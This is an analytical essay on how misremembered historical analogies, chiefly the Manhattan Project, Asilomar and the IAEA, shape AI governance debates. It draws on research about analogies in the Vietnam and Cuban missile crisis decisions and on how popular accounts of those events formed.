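# How misremembered historical analogies distort reasoning about AI governance

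## What a historical analogy claims, and where it can fail

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case (the target case) will go as a past case (the source case) did, or that people should handle it the same way. Such arguments are common in debates over AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of them concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a handful of companies build at great cost. Frontier AI has little history of its own, so officials, executives and their critics turn to cases such as the Manhattan Project, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the early internet. They often use the popular version of a case, the short account that circulates in speeches, films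 and policy papers. This version can differ a good deal from the documented record, which is what archives and historians' research show, including what they leave in dispute.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that advises Congress, made one such argument in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain. They wanted multiyear contracts and money for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to get a "DX" rating, the top grade in the Pentagon's priority system, which makes suppliers fill those orders ahead of others. All twelve members voted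 for the report.

In their recommendation, the commissioners did not explain what the Manhattan Project was (the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs) or why it worked, presumably because they expected every reader to know. Three months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the story in front of J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos. As Kirsten Laskey reported in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*, Wright said that the project came together in two and a half years and got the bomb ahead of America's enemies. He credited it with ending the Second World War, saving tens of thousands of American lives and setting the country up to win the Cold War. He described AI as the next such race and said that finishing second would be "equally harrowing". The commissioners may have had a somewhat different story in mind, but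 it is hard to tell because they did not spell it out.

### Four premises

Wright's history and the commission's proposal together make a complete argument, and it rests on four premises.

1. *The event happened the way the story has it.* The United States ran a crash programme in a race against its enemies and had the bomb first, in about two and a half years.
2. *The outcome had the cause it has in the story.* Money, talent and priority, concentrated by the state, produced the bomb in time, and the bomb brought victory.
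3. *The target case shares that cause.* The same concentration of effort would produce AGI before China has it, and AGI would bring a comparable advantage.
4. *No other difference cancels the inference.* Nothing peculiar to AI, such as the ease of copying a finished system or the difficulty of making it do what its owners intend, would wipe out the benefit of getting there first.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give the whole set about a 41 per cent chance. Real premises are rarely independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how an argument can seem solid at every step and still be more likely to fail than to hold. A false premise does not show that the policy is bad, but Congress would have to justify funding AGI on other grounds.

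Facts and causes need separate checking, because an account can get every date right and still get the explanation wrong. Japan announced its surrender within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but historians still argue over how far the bombs brought it about, and Wright's version depends on the answer.

### Three kinds of error

A record error is a mistake about what happened in the source case, or why, and it makes one of the two premises about the past false. Some record errors are harmless. Wright's figure of two and a half years roughly fits the Los Alamos laboratory, which opened in 1943, but *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, dates the Army's formal project to June 1942. The extra months make little difference to the argument for an AI programme. Other record errors remove a fact that the argument needs. Commentators cite Asilomar,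 where biologists met to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, as proof that scientists can govern risky research by themselves. But Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a much larger process that involved many non-scientists.

A comparison error is a mistake about whether the target case resembles the source case in the respects that matter, and it breaks one of the two premises about the present. People can make this error even when they have the history right. Matthijs Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, a survey of analogies for AI, gives an example from the debate over whether researchers should publish AI systems that criminals could misuse. Those in favour of publishing point to computer security. They are right that disclosing software flaws has traditionally helped defenders, who can then patch them. But a misused AI system may exploit weaknesses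 in society, such as what people believe or whom they trust, and these can be much harder to patch, or impossible.

Selection errors happen before anyone states a premise, when someone picks a source case because it is familiar or convenient and ignores cases that support the opposite conclusion. Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators and policymakers focus on a single episode, most often the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. Their essay discusses nuclear weapons and biotechnology alongside a much less famous case, the use of forensic technologies in American courts.

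All four premises can be true of a badly chosen case, so selection errors are hard to spot by examining the argument alone. The commission's recommendation, for example, leaves out the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993. Maas describes it as a $1 billion programme to achieve "machines that think", which it failed to do. As an American government programme aimed at machine intelligence, it seems a closer match than the atomic bomb project. Its failure doesn't show that a new programme would fail, because the computers of the 1980s were far less powerful than today's. But a legislator who knew both cases would be less confident that concentrated public money explained the success in 1945.

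### Base rates, precedents and metaphors

The usual remedy for a selection error is a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome across a whole class of cases, such as the share of government crash programmes that reached their goal. People switch between arguing from a single case and arguing from a base rate without noticing. When the commission's report came out, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "throughout history" the countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". "Often" is a claim about frequency, so to support it Helberg would need to count the countries that came first and gained little, and a single case, however accurate, cannot replace that count.

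Legal precedent has the same form as a historical analogy, since a judge also argues from an old case to a new one. But in a common-law system a higher court's earlier ruling binds the judge, while an analogy to the Manhattan Project has no such authority and can persuade only to the extent that its premises hold.

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another and need not predict anything. Calling an AI system a "black box" means that its workings are obscure, not that AI will develop as some earlier technology did. "Frontier", the standard term for the most advanced systems, is also a metaphor. Maas observes that it suggests both danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little organised oversight, so the term already implies something about how AI is governed.

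### How common the practice is

Maas collected 55 such comparisons from expert, policy and public debate and sorted them under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, and what side effects it has. They include AI as a brain, an alien, a stochastic parrot, a slave, a judge and a pollutant. Only a few of the 55 draw on history, chiefly those with nuclear weapons, electricity, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Making Science Public (2025), a blog about the language of science, has since counted dozens of new academic papers on AI metaphors.

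Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably and holds that neither can be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for most of the list, since it would be odd to call "alien" false. But a historical analogy can be wrong, because half of its premises are statements about the past, which can be false just as a date or a casualty figure can.

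Rebecca Gibbons judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that by September 2026 the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons had "won out" over all others. Official usage supports this, at least in Washington. Four days after speaking in Los Alamos, Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched its uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said in remarks that the Nashville station WPLN recorded, adding that it was critical that the United States win this race as well. A photograph in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* shows Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, standing next to him. No private company in 1942 was in OpenAI's position of already having the most advanced version of the technology.

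President Trump made the comparison that November in Executive Order 14363, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he described as "instrumental to our victory in World War II". The Genesis Mission is a scientific programme. The Energy Department is to link its supercomputers and federal research data in one platform, train AI models on the data and, within 270 days, try to show the platform working on at least one national problem.

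Trump claims less than Wright. He calls the bomb project "instrumental", which is weaker than saying that the bomb ended the war, and he likens the mission to it in urgency and ambition without predicting that the mission will succeed for the same reasons. An error about the history would therefore do less damage here, since the platform could be worth building even if the bomb had not shortened the war at all. Lindsay McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration also likened the mission to the Apollo programme. The bomb project was secret and military, while Apollo was a civilian effort that people watched on television, so an official who can cite either can choose the one that suits the policy.

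Advocates of restraint also use nuclear analogies. Gibbons notes proposals to apply lessons from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to AI, or to set up an AI body like the IAEA. In the same month, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation modeled on that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

### Why critics leave the record alone

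Critics of these analogies usually attack the comparison, arguing for instance that AI is software and uranium is not, without questioning the history. *The Possibility of Creating an IAEA Analogue for AI Assessed* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thought an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. His objection is about AI and leaves open the historical question of whether, and how, the IAEA itself ever controlled the spread of nuclear technology. The answer could help or hurt the proposal.

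In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a *Financial Times* column, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the Manhattan Project was state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms in private companies and now depends on Wall Street. He corrects the popular version of the history on one point, noting that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but that the threat to humanity as a whole arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Yet he repeats the popular version when he contrasts today's executives with ascetic bomb makers who wrestled with their consciences. Critics who want a sharp contrast have their own reasons to keep the story simple, as do critics who want to reverse its moral. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats the project as a cautionary tale about science in the service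 of state power, a lesson that also depends on a particular account of what happened and why.

People probably neglect to check the history partly because it takes more work than checking the comparison. Anyone who works on AI can easily name a difference between a language model and a lump of uranium. Finding out what the Army knew about the German bomb programme in 1943 means reading outside one's field, and it can look pedantic in a debate where both sides grew up watching the same films. Even careful writers overlook this check. Maas ends with questions for testing an analogy: which features of AI it emphasises, which it hides, what other comparison someone could have chosen, and what each implies for regulation. These are good questions, and asking them would catch many comparison errors and selection errors, but none of them is about whether the past event took place as described.

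Pointing out a difference between two events does little to refute an analogy, because any two events differ in countless ways. A critic has to show that the difference undermines the specific inference being drawn. For example, the fact that AI is software is a strong objection to a plan to monitor it by weighing and counting material, as inspectors do with uranium, but it is little objection to the claim that a large budget under one director speeds up research, which is the claim the commission needed.

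Someone who objects only to the comparison, for example by saying that computer code is not bacteria, can also miss cases where correcting the history would reverse the argument. Asilomar is usually cited in support of self-regulation, but it may be better evidence for public oversight. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that after Asilomar, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent months on public hearings about recombinant DNA, passed rules stricter than the federal ones, and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

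## How an analogy steers a decision

A mistaken account of Asilomar or the Manhattan Project can affect AI policy if policymakers reason from it themselves or use it to win support for something they already want. Political scientists and psychologists have studied both uses, mostly in decisions about war, where officials often argue from history and archives eventually open.

### What comes to mind

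*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) describes analogical reasoning as four steps. A person facing an unfamiliar situation recalls a familiar one, matches the people and events in the two, uses the match to draw inferences about the unfamiliar one, and checks those inferences against the facts. Earlier experiments had shown that people who are given two cases match them fairly well, looking for similar causes and ignoring superficial likenesses. But superficial likenesses strongly influence which case people recall, so even a careful comparison can start from a case recalled for a poor reason.

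Early in the First World War, Woodrow Wilson feared that quarrels with Britain over American rights at sea would end in war, as they had in 1812. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) quotes his reasoning: "Madison and I are the only two Princeton men that have become President." The two disputes had something in common, but where James Madison went to university was irrelevant to the comparison.

In *Seeing the Past in the Present*, Gilovich (1981) tested whether such irrelevant likenesses change what people recommend. He gave 42 political science undergraduates a hypothetical international crisis to resolve and included irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. The students' recommendations varied with which war the details recalled. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description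 included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. The samples were small and the answers had no real consequences. Still, the coaches judged players for a living, which suggests that expertise gives limited protection against irrelevant comparisons.

*Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's reasons why some events come to mind more readily than others. In his account, politicians draw on what they experienced at first hand, on events that marked their generation as it became politically aware, and on the last war their country fought. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, had judged Hitler better than most in the 1930s. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized the Suez Canal, Eden saw the same pattern and wrote to President Eisenhower that this was the "opening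 gambit" of a larger plan. Eisenhower did not accept the comparison, and American pressure forced British and French troops out of Egypt.

An event that someone lived through is vivid but not necessarily a good guide. Jervis thought that people "pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened". Survey evidence supports part of his account. Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, asked people in five American states whether the Iraq war was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. Those who had been alive during the Vietnam War chose Vietnam disproportionately often, though this was not limited to people who had been young adults at the time.

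Mumford adds events that are famous in every generation, such as the Munich agreement of 1938. Most of the events used as analogies in the AI debate are probably of this kind. Many officials remember the early internet, but hardly anyone now making AI policy remembers the Manhattan Project or the founding of the IAEA first-hand. Policymakers know these events mainly through the popular version and have no experience to check it against.

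### Filling the gaps

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam, whose government was losing ground to a communist insurgency backed by North Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against it. Three colleagues attacked his case, and then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war than going in. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked.

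At Munich, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia. In the popular version, this concession encouraged Hitler to seek more and made the Second World War inevitable, whereas a firm refusal would have stopped him.

Khong writes the logic of such an argument as AX : BX :: AY : BY. Events A and B share feature X, and A also had feature Y, so B will have Y too. In Lodge's case, A is Munich, B is Vietnam, X is Western indolence and Y is a world war. Nobody in the room could know what would follow if the United States stayed out of Vietnam, but Lodge used the analogy to predict a world war.

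The inference from Munich works only if Britain's failure to stand firm caused the war in 1939, and that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, calls this assumption unproven and controversial. Gural, in *Is This Another Munich?*, points out that the British army could not have fought on the continent in 1938, that France had prepared for defence and that Stalin had purged most of his officer corps. On this reading, Chamberlain was partly buying time. Historians still disagree about whether the Allies would have done better to fight that year, but people who cite Munich in a meeting rarely mention this.

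An analogy also influenced Chamberlain's policy. According to Khong, British and French leaders were conciliatory towards Germany in the 1930s partly because they thought overreaction and rigid diplomacy had caused the First World War.

People can draw opposite lessons from the same war. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports two experiments based on this, one with 132 students, mostly Belgian, and one with 392 British adults. Half the participants read that harsh treatment of Germany in the 1919 Versailles treaty had helped cause the Second World War, and the other half read that appeasement at Munich had. Everyone then read an invented news article in which the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave. The psychologists expected participants to be more pessimistic when the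 American approach matched the mistake they had read about.

They ran two more experiments with other events, and the results varied. Across all four experiments, the effect was tiny, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it was about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. That is still modest, but it matters for AI because many of the people voting on policy know far less about the technology than the people they are regulating.

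Spellman and Holyoak studied how people match the figures in a current crisis to those in a past one. In the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War, after President George H. W. Bush had persuaded much of the public that Saddam Hussein was another Hitler, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to assume the comparison was right and match the other people and countries to their World War II counterparts. Forty-one students gave no match for Bush, the United States or both. Of the 42 who gave usable answers, 21 matched Bush to Franklin Roosevelt and the United States to its wartime self, while 13 matched Bush to Winston Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only eight matched Bush to the leader of one country and the United States to a different country.

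In a follow-up, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but stressing different people and countries. Students who read a history centred on Churchill and Britain mostly matched Bush to Churchill, while those who read one centred on Roosevelt and the United States mostly matched him to Roosevelt. When the history stressed one country's leader and the other country's war effort, students still tended to match Bush and his country to a leader and that leader's own country.

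A writer can change who fills which role in an analogy without getting any facts wrong. Once people have settled one role, they tend to fill the others to match. Someone who casts AGI as the atomic bomb and today's United States as the United States of 1942 will easily cast China as Nazi Germany, without asking whether the Soviet Union would fit better. In Spellman and Holyoak's experiments, however, students matched roles but did not recommend policies, so the results lend little support to the researchers' own remark that it would be no great exaggeration to say America "went to war over an analogy".

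### Six tasks, and Vietnam in 1965

Khong's book is the most detailed attempt to show how analogies affected a real decision. He argues that policymakers get six things from an analogy, and that the Korean War analogy, which he considers the most influential in 1965, provided all six.

1. *A definition of the situation.* North Vietnam was attacking South Vietnam, as North Korea had attacked South Korea in 1950.
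2. *The stakes.* They were very high, because an unopposed attack would encourage others and make American promises worthless.
3. *A response.* The United States should send its own troops.
4. *The chances of success.* They looked good, since American intervention had preserved South Korea.
5. *The morality of the response.* Defending a victim of aggression was right.
6. *The dangers.* China might join the war, as it did in Korea when American forces advanced towards its border.

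The first three tasks involve working out what kind of problem policymakers have and what to do about it, and the last three involve judging the proposed solution. According to one reader's notes on *Analogies at War*, an analogy also filters information in Khong's account. Policymakers accept news that fits the analogy and discount news that does not, which helps explain why a poor analogy can stay in use for years.

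Johnson's public account of the war shows such a filter, or at least a willingness to set awkward facts aside. In a 1965 speech that the historian KC Johnson has posted online, the president called it the "first reality" that North Vietnam had attacked an independent nation. He admitted that some South Vietnamese were taking part in attacking their own government, but moved straight on to the men and supplies coming from the north. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that outside communist powers directed the Korean conflict, while the one in Vietnam had local roots. If so, American officials were right about Korea but wrong to think Vietnam was like it.

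Johnson had to decide how to fight as well as whether to. American air strikes and ground troops had failed to turn the war around that spring, and by summer the insurgents were again mounting large attacks, according to an extract on Famous Trials from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. In the air, Johnson could continue occasional reprisals, bomb heavily and continuously (the "fast squeeze"), or step up the attacks gradually (the "slow squeeze"). On the ground, he could withdraw, carry on as before, or send the 100,000 troops. He could also go further by ordering heavy Strategic Air Command attacks, or by calling up the reserves and declaring an emergency.

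Johnson chose the slow squeeze and the 100,000 troops. Ball and Clark Clifford, an outside adviser, had wanted to do less, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to do much more. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had wanted to call up the reserves as well as send the troops.

The Munich analogy gave Johnson a reason to fight, but it cannot explain why he chose this option, because on its own it favoured the harsher ones at least as much. In Korea, General Douglas MacArthur had used it to argue for a harsher course, protesting that stopping short of the Chinese border would appease China as the British had appeased Hitler.

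The third major analogy was with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communist forces defeated the French in 1954. It suggested that the United States would look like another colonial power, lose support at home and be defeated too. Anyone who took it seriously had a reason to withdraw, or at least to send no more troops. Officials discussed the analogy in a White House memorandum of 30 June 1965, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, subtitled "A Useful Analogy?" and available on the Digital History site. The memorandum first noted that France, unlike the United States, had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule.

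The Korean analogy fits the choice better than either. It gave a reason to fight and a reason to hold back, because heavy bombing or full mobilisation might bring China in again. Sending troops while gradually raising the pressure was the option that satisfied both. The United States lost the war in Vietnam rather than repeating the outcome in Korea. According to Khong, more than 50,000 American soldiers and millions of Vietnamese died.

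Reasoning from history can also end well. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy rejected an air strike on Soviet missile sites partly because he worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and partly because he did not want the United States to launch a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The second reason was a moral judgement, the fifth of Khong's tasks. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

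### Guide or justification

Sceptics think this account overstates the influence of analogies. In their view, leaders choose a policy for strategic or domestic reasons and then look for a historical example to persuade others to support it. If they are right, we can learn from Lodge's outburst how he hoped to win the argument, but not how he reached his opinion.

Leaders have a motive to justify their decisions with historical analogies. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president responding to a foreign policy problem. When the president justified the response with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than when he offered no analogy. Analogies worked better than an appeal to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned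 grounds, such as expert advice. Earlier studies had mostly found weak effects or none, so the figure may not hold for every topic.

Khong answers the sceptics with two kinds of evidence, the first of which is that policymakers used analogies in private. A leader who needs an analogy only to persuade the public has no reason to keep using it when the public isn't listening. Khong interviewed senior officials, read declassified papers and counted the analogies that policymakers used in public and in private between 1950 and 1966. The July meeting was private, and the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* records that McNamara passed round a top secret paper and then took it back. But Lodge was trying to defeat Ball, so he may have used his analogy to persuade the others there. A note that Johnson scribbled to himself while considering intervention is better evidence, because he had no obvious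 audience to persuade. It read: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand."

The other kind of evidence is that the analogy matches the details of the policy. A general wish to contain communism explains why Johnson intervened, but the Korean analogy explains why he rejected harsher options that would have served that aim as well or better.

Khong's test is clever, but it does not rule out every rival explanation. A president who feared alarming voters would also have avoided calling up the reserves, and one who wanted to keep his advisers together might have chosen a policy between those of Ball and the Joint Chiefs. Officials could also see that China had a large army next door to Vietnam without recalling the Korean War. Khong's evidence is strong against the claim that analogies only justify decisions already made, but weaker as proof that the Korean analogy determined this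 one.

Mumford accepts that analogies once guided decisions but argues that since 2001 leaders have increasingly used them to justify policies chosen on ideological grounds. He cites President George W. Bush's description of terrorists as "the heirs to fascism" and the constant references to Munich before the invasion of Iraq. Opponents of the war used Vietnam in the same way.

His examples show that such uses were common, but he does not count them or compare them with an earlier period, and his own article contains contrary evidence. Eden's 1956 letter was an attempt to persuade. At a National Security Council meeting the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking of the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. His own reference point was Vietnam, which appears to have guided his conclusion that Americans should prepare for a long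 war.

One use can also lead to the other. An official may choose an analogy to promote a policy and come to believe it, or reason from one sincerely and then find that it persuades others. Even an analogy that played no part in forming a proposal can influence the people who hear it. If the members of the U.S.-China Commission wanted a large AGI programme for other reasons and added the comparison to the Manhattan Project afterwards, a senator could still vote for the programme because of that comparison.

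### Telling them apart in AI policy

Dated private papers would be the best evidence of whether an analogy guided a decision or was used to justify it. If drafts and emails showed that officials discussed the Manhattan Project before they settled on a programme, and kept returning to it when nobody needed persuading, that would suggest the comparison guided them. A comparison that first appeared in the press release would more likely be a justification. Khong could work from declassified files more than two decades after the decisions he studied. Most of the equivalent papers on AI will stay closed for some time, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

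The details of a proposal can help show whether an analogy shaped it. An official who reasons from a historical case should want to copy what was distinctive about it, even where that is inconvenient. The commission's requests for long contracts, money and priority would suit almost any large defence programme. This suggests that the Manhattan Project may have been mainly a label, though a short recommendation may leave out the thinking behind it. The same test applies to people who want an IAEA for AI. The agency's safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether civilian nuclear material is diverted to weapons. People who have worked out what would replace these for AI are probably reasoning from the agency, while those who just want some international body may only be borrowing its name.

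Another sign is how easily people swap one historical case for another. Members of the Trump administration did this with the Manhattan Project and Apollo when they promoted the Genesis Mission. If an official would recommend the same thing whichever case they cited, the case probably didn't lead them to the recommendation.

Correcting the history would be a more direct test. A researcher could ask officials for a recommendation and their reasons, show half of them a well-documented correction to the case they relied on, and then ask everyone again. If those who saw the correction changed their recommendations more often than the rest, the analogy had influenced what they recommended. If they did not, the analogy may have been only rhetorical, or the officials may have had other good reasons for the policy, which the researcher would have to ask about.

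## How an event becomes a popular story

Americans drew a lesson from Kennedy's success in the missile crisis, but for about 25 years the account they relied on left out part of the settlement. Other popular stories have formed in much the same way. Participants write the first accounts, as some of the scientists at Asilomar did, and official secrecy keeps certain facts out. A gripping book or film turns the remaining facts into a dramatic story. Later authors then cite the book, or each other, because the archive is closed or the story already seems settled.

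### The missile crisis

Kennedy announced the naval blockade on 22 October 1962, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. In public, the United States offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. In the popular version, Kennedy won by standing firm. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, calls this the "finest hour" interpretation and says it dominated scholarship as well as public opinion into the mid-1980s.

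Kennedy had also agreed to a trade. On 27 October, Khrushchev demanded that the United States take its Jupiter nuclear missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy ignored the demand in his formal reply, but that evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, has posted Dobrynin's cable to Moscow about the meeting. According to the cable, Robert Kennedy said that the president could withdraw the missiles in four or five months but could say nothing about it in public, because an announcement would tear NATO apart.

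The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts how the Kennedys worked to hide the trade. Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, the president telephoned his three living predecessors and misled each of them. "We rejected that," he told Harry Truman about the demand over Turkey. When Khrushchev sent a private letter confirming the bargain, Robert Kennedy handed it back to Dobrynin and said it could damage his political career if it ever surfaced.

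President Kennedy also helped two friendly journalists, Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop, write an inside account for the *Saturday Evening Post*. They quoted Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, as saying, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." An unnamed official told them that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" because he favoured trading bases. According to the historian Gregg Herken, that official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft. The marked page no longer exists, so Herken relied on Alsop's letters and on interviews with his family. If Herken is right, Kennedy used the Munich analogy to discredit an adviser who had recommended roughly what Kennedy himself had secretly done.

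After Kennedy's assassination in 1963, his aides wrote the first histories. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, and Arthur Schlesinger both published admiring books in 1965 that left out the trade. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, the year after he was assassinated. In it he tells Dobrynin there can be no quid pro quo, though he expects the missiles in Turkey will be gone soon anyway. Twenty years later, at a conference in Moscow, Sorensen admitted that he had edited the book and that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit that this was part of the deal". He had cut the passage because the deal was still secret.

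Khrushchev had already described the trade in a volume of memoirs published in 1974, where he said that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. Many scholars came to suspect a deal, but Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, kept insisting that there had been only an informal assurance. Khrushchev's version was probably easy to dismiss because, as a deposed Soviet leader, he had an obvious motive to claim that he had got something in return.

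Scholars began to get the American documents and tapes from the Cuban missile crisis only in the late 1980s. By then a generation of students had learned about the crisis from books written without them. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the political scientist Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) dominated the literature of the 1970s. Allison used the crisis to compare theories of how governments make decisions.

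Some authors kept relying on the memoirs after the tapes came out. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy took credit for the idea of answering Khrushchev's earlier, milder letter and ignoring the demand over Turkey. History News Network notes that Sorensen had credited the president with the idea in 1965 but let Robert Kennedy's claim stand when he completed the memoir. Schlesinger praised the idea's "breathtaking simplicity". Another article on History News Network criticises a later author, Hayes, for repeating the story, including Schlesinger's phrase, although the tapes contradict it.

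The most famous scene of the Cuban missile crisis, the "eyeball to eyeball" confrontation between Soviet missile ships and the U.S. Navy on 24 October, never took place. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, used Soviet and American records to show that Khrushchev had turned the ships round more than 24 hours earlier. But the scene was easy to understand and film, and it remains a staple of the popular version.

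### What the false version taught

Clark Clifford, who had advised Johnson to do less in Vietnam, later wrote that the architects of the war were "deeply influenced by the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis". According to Dobbs, Clifford thought they believed controlled escalation had worked on Khrushchev and would work on North Vietnam. The missile crisis may therefore also have inspired Johnson's "slow squeeze", along with the Korean analogy that Khong emphasises.

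Johnson did not know about the trade, and Bernstein wonders whether he would have negotiated more seriously over Vietnam if he had. The concealment may have misled the president and the public, but it cannot explain what his senior advisers thought. Bundy, Rusk and McNamara were all in the room when Kennedy decided to make the offer, and all three went on to support the war. Ball was there too, and he opposed the war.

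The false version was still in use four decades later. Five months before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush praised Kennedy for being willing to use force against a new kind of danger. Dobbs notes that Bush omitted Kennedy's stubborn resistance to advisers who wanted a military strike.

Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, takes nearly the opposite lesson from the corrected record. In *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman), an interview for the fiftieth anniversary, he says that a diplomatic compromise settled the crisis and that American leaders should look for compromises with Iran and the Taliban. Sestanovich (2012) disagrees in *Of Myths and Missiles*. He notes that before Khrushchev heard about the offer on Turkey, he told his colleagues that he was going to back down. Sestanovich thinks that fear of an American attack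 changed Khrushchev's mind.

In comments that the National Security Archive prints alongside the cable, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that the offer gave Khrushchev a positive reason to withdraw and that threats alone might have failed. If Sestanovich has the order of events right, the offer cannot have caused Khrushchev's initial decision, though it may have made that decision easier for him to accept.

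The correction therefore supports a narrower lesson than Gelb's. Kennedy combined a threat with one public and one secret concession, so his success is not evidence that threats work without concessions. How much each part contributed is still disputed. Whatever the answer, Dobbs adds that someone who studies only Kennedy's nerve will miss how easily an accident could have started a war. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union for 90 minutes without authorisation, and neither leader could control it.

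### The official history of the bomb

The US government released the first history of the atomic bomb within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, chaired the physics department at Princeton and had worked on the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two reasons for publishing it. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it to know that they could now discuss what was in the report but had to keep everything else secret.

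Groves's aim limited what Smyth could include. The security rules allowed only material that was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics met this test more easily than the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had turned the physics into a weapon. Schwartz (2008), in *The making of the history of the atomic bomb*, argued that these rules, together with Smyth's own interests, made the bomb look like the work of physicists, and that later histories inherited the bias. Wellerstein largely agrees but thinks that readers of Schwartz have underestimated the physicists' attachment to their field. At Los Alamos in August 1944, the divisions defined by their physics had about 20 per cent of the staff, only slightly more than administration.

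The book edition of the Smyth Report on the Manhattan Project sold out its first 60,000 copies on the day of publication, according to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025). The physicist Frank von Hippel objected to the article's title in a letter to the magazine that published it, because the information in the report was accurate. Smyth had also warned readers in his preface that secrecy had affected the report's "general emphasis". Still, a reader who relied on his account alone to use the project as a model for AI would look for brilliant theorists and might overlook the factories that the project also depended on.

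People who correct a popular version can also go too far. In 2017, the historian of science Jimena Canales proposed in *The Atlantic* that officials had emphasized physics so that the public would not associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein found no evidence for this in the archive. Officials began to fear the association only after Japanese reports of radiation sickness. Smyth's text was already final by 31 July, six days before Hiroshima.

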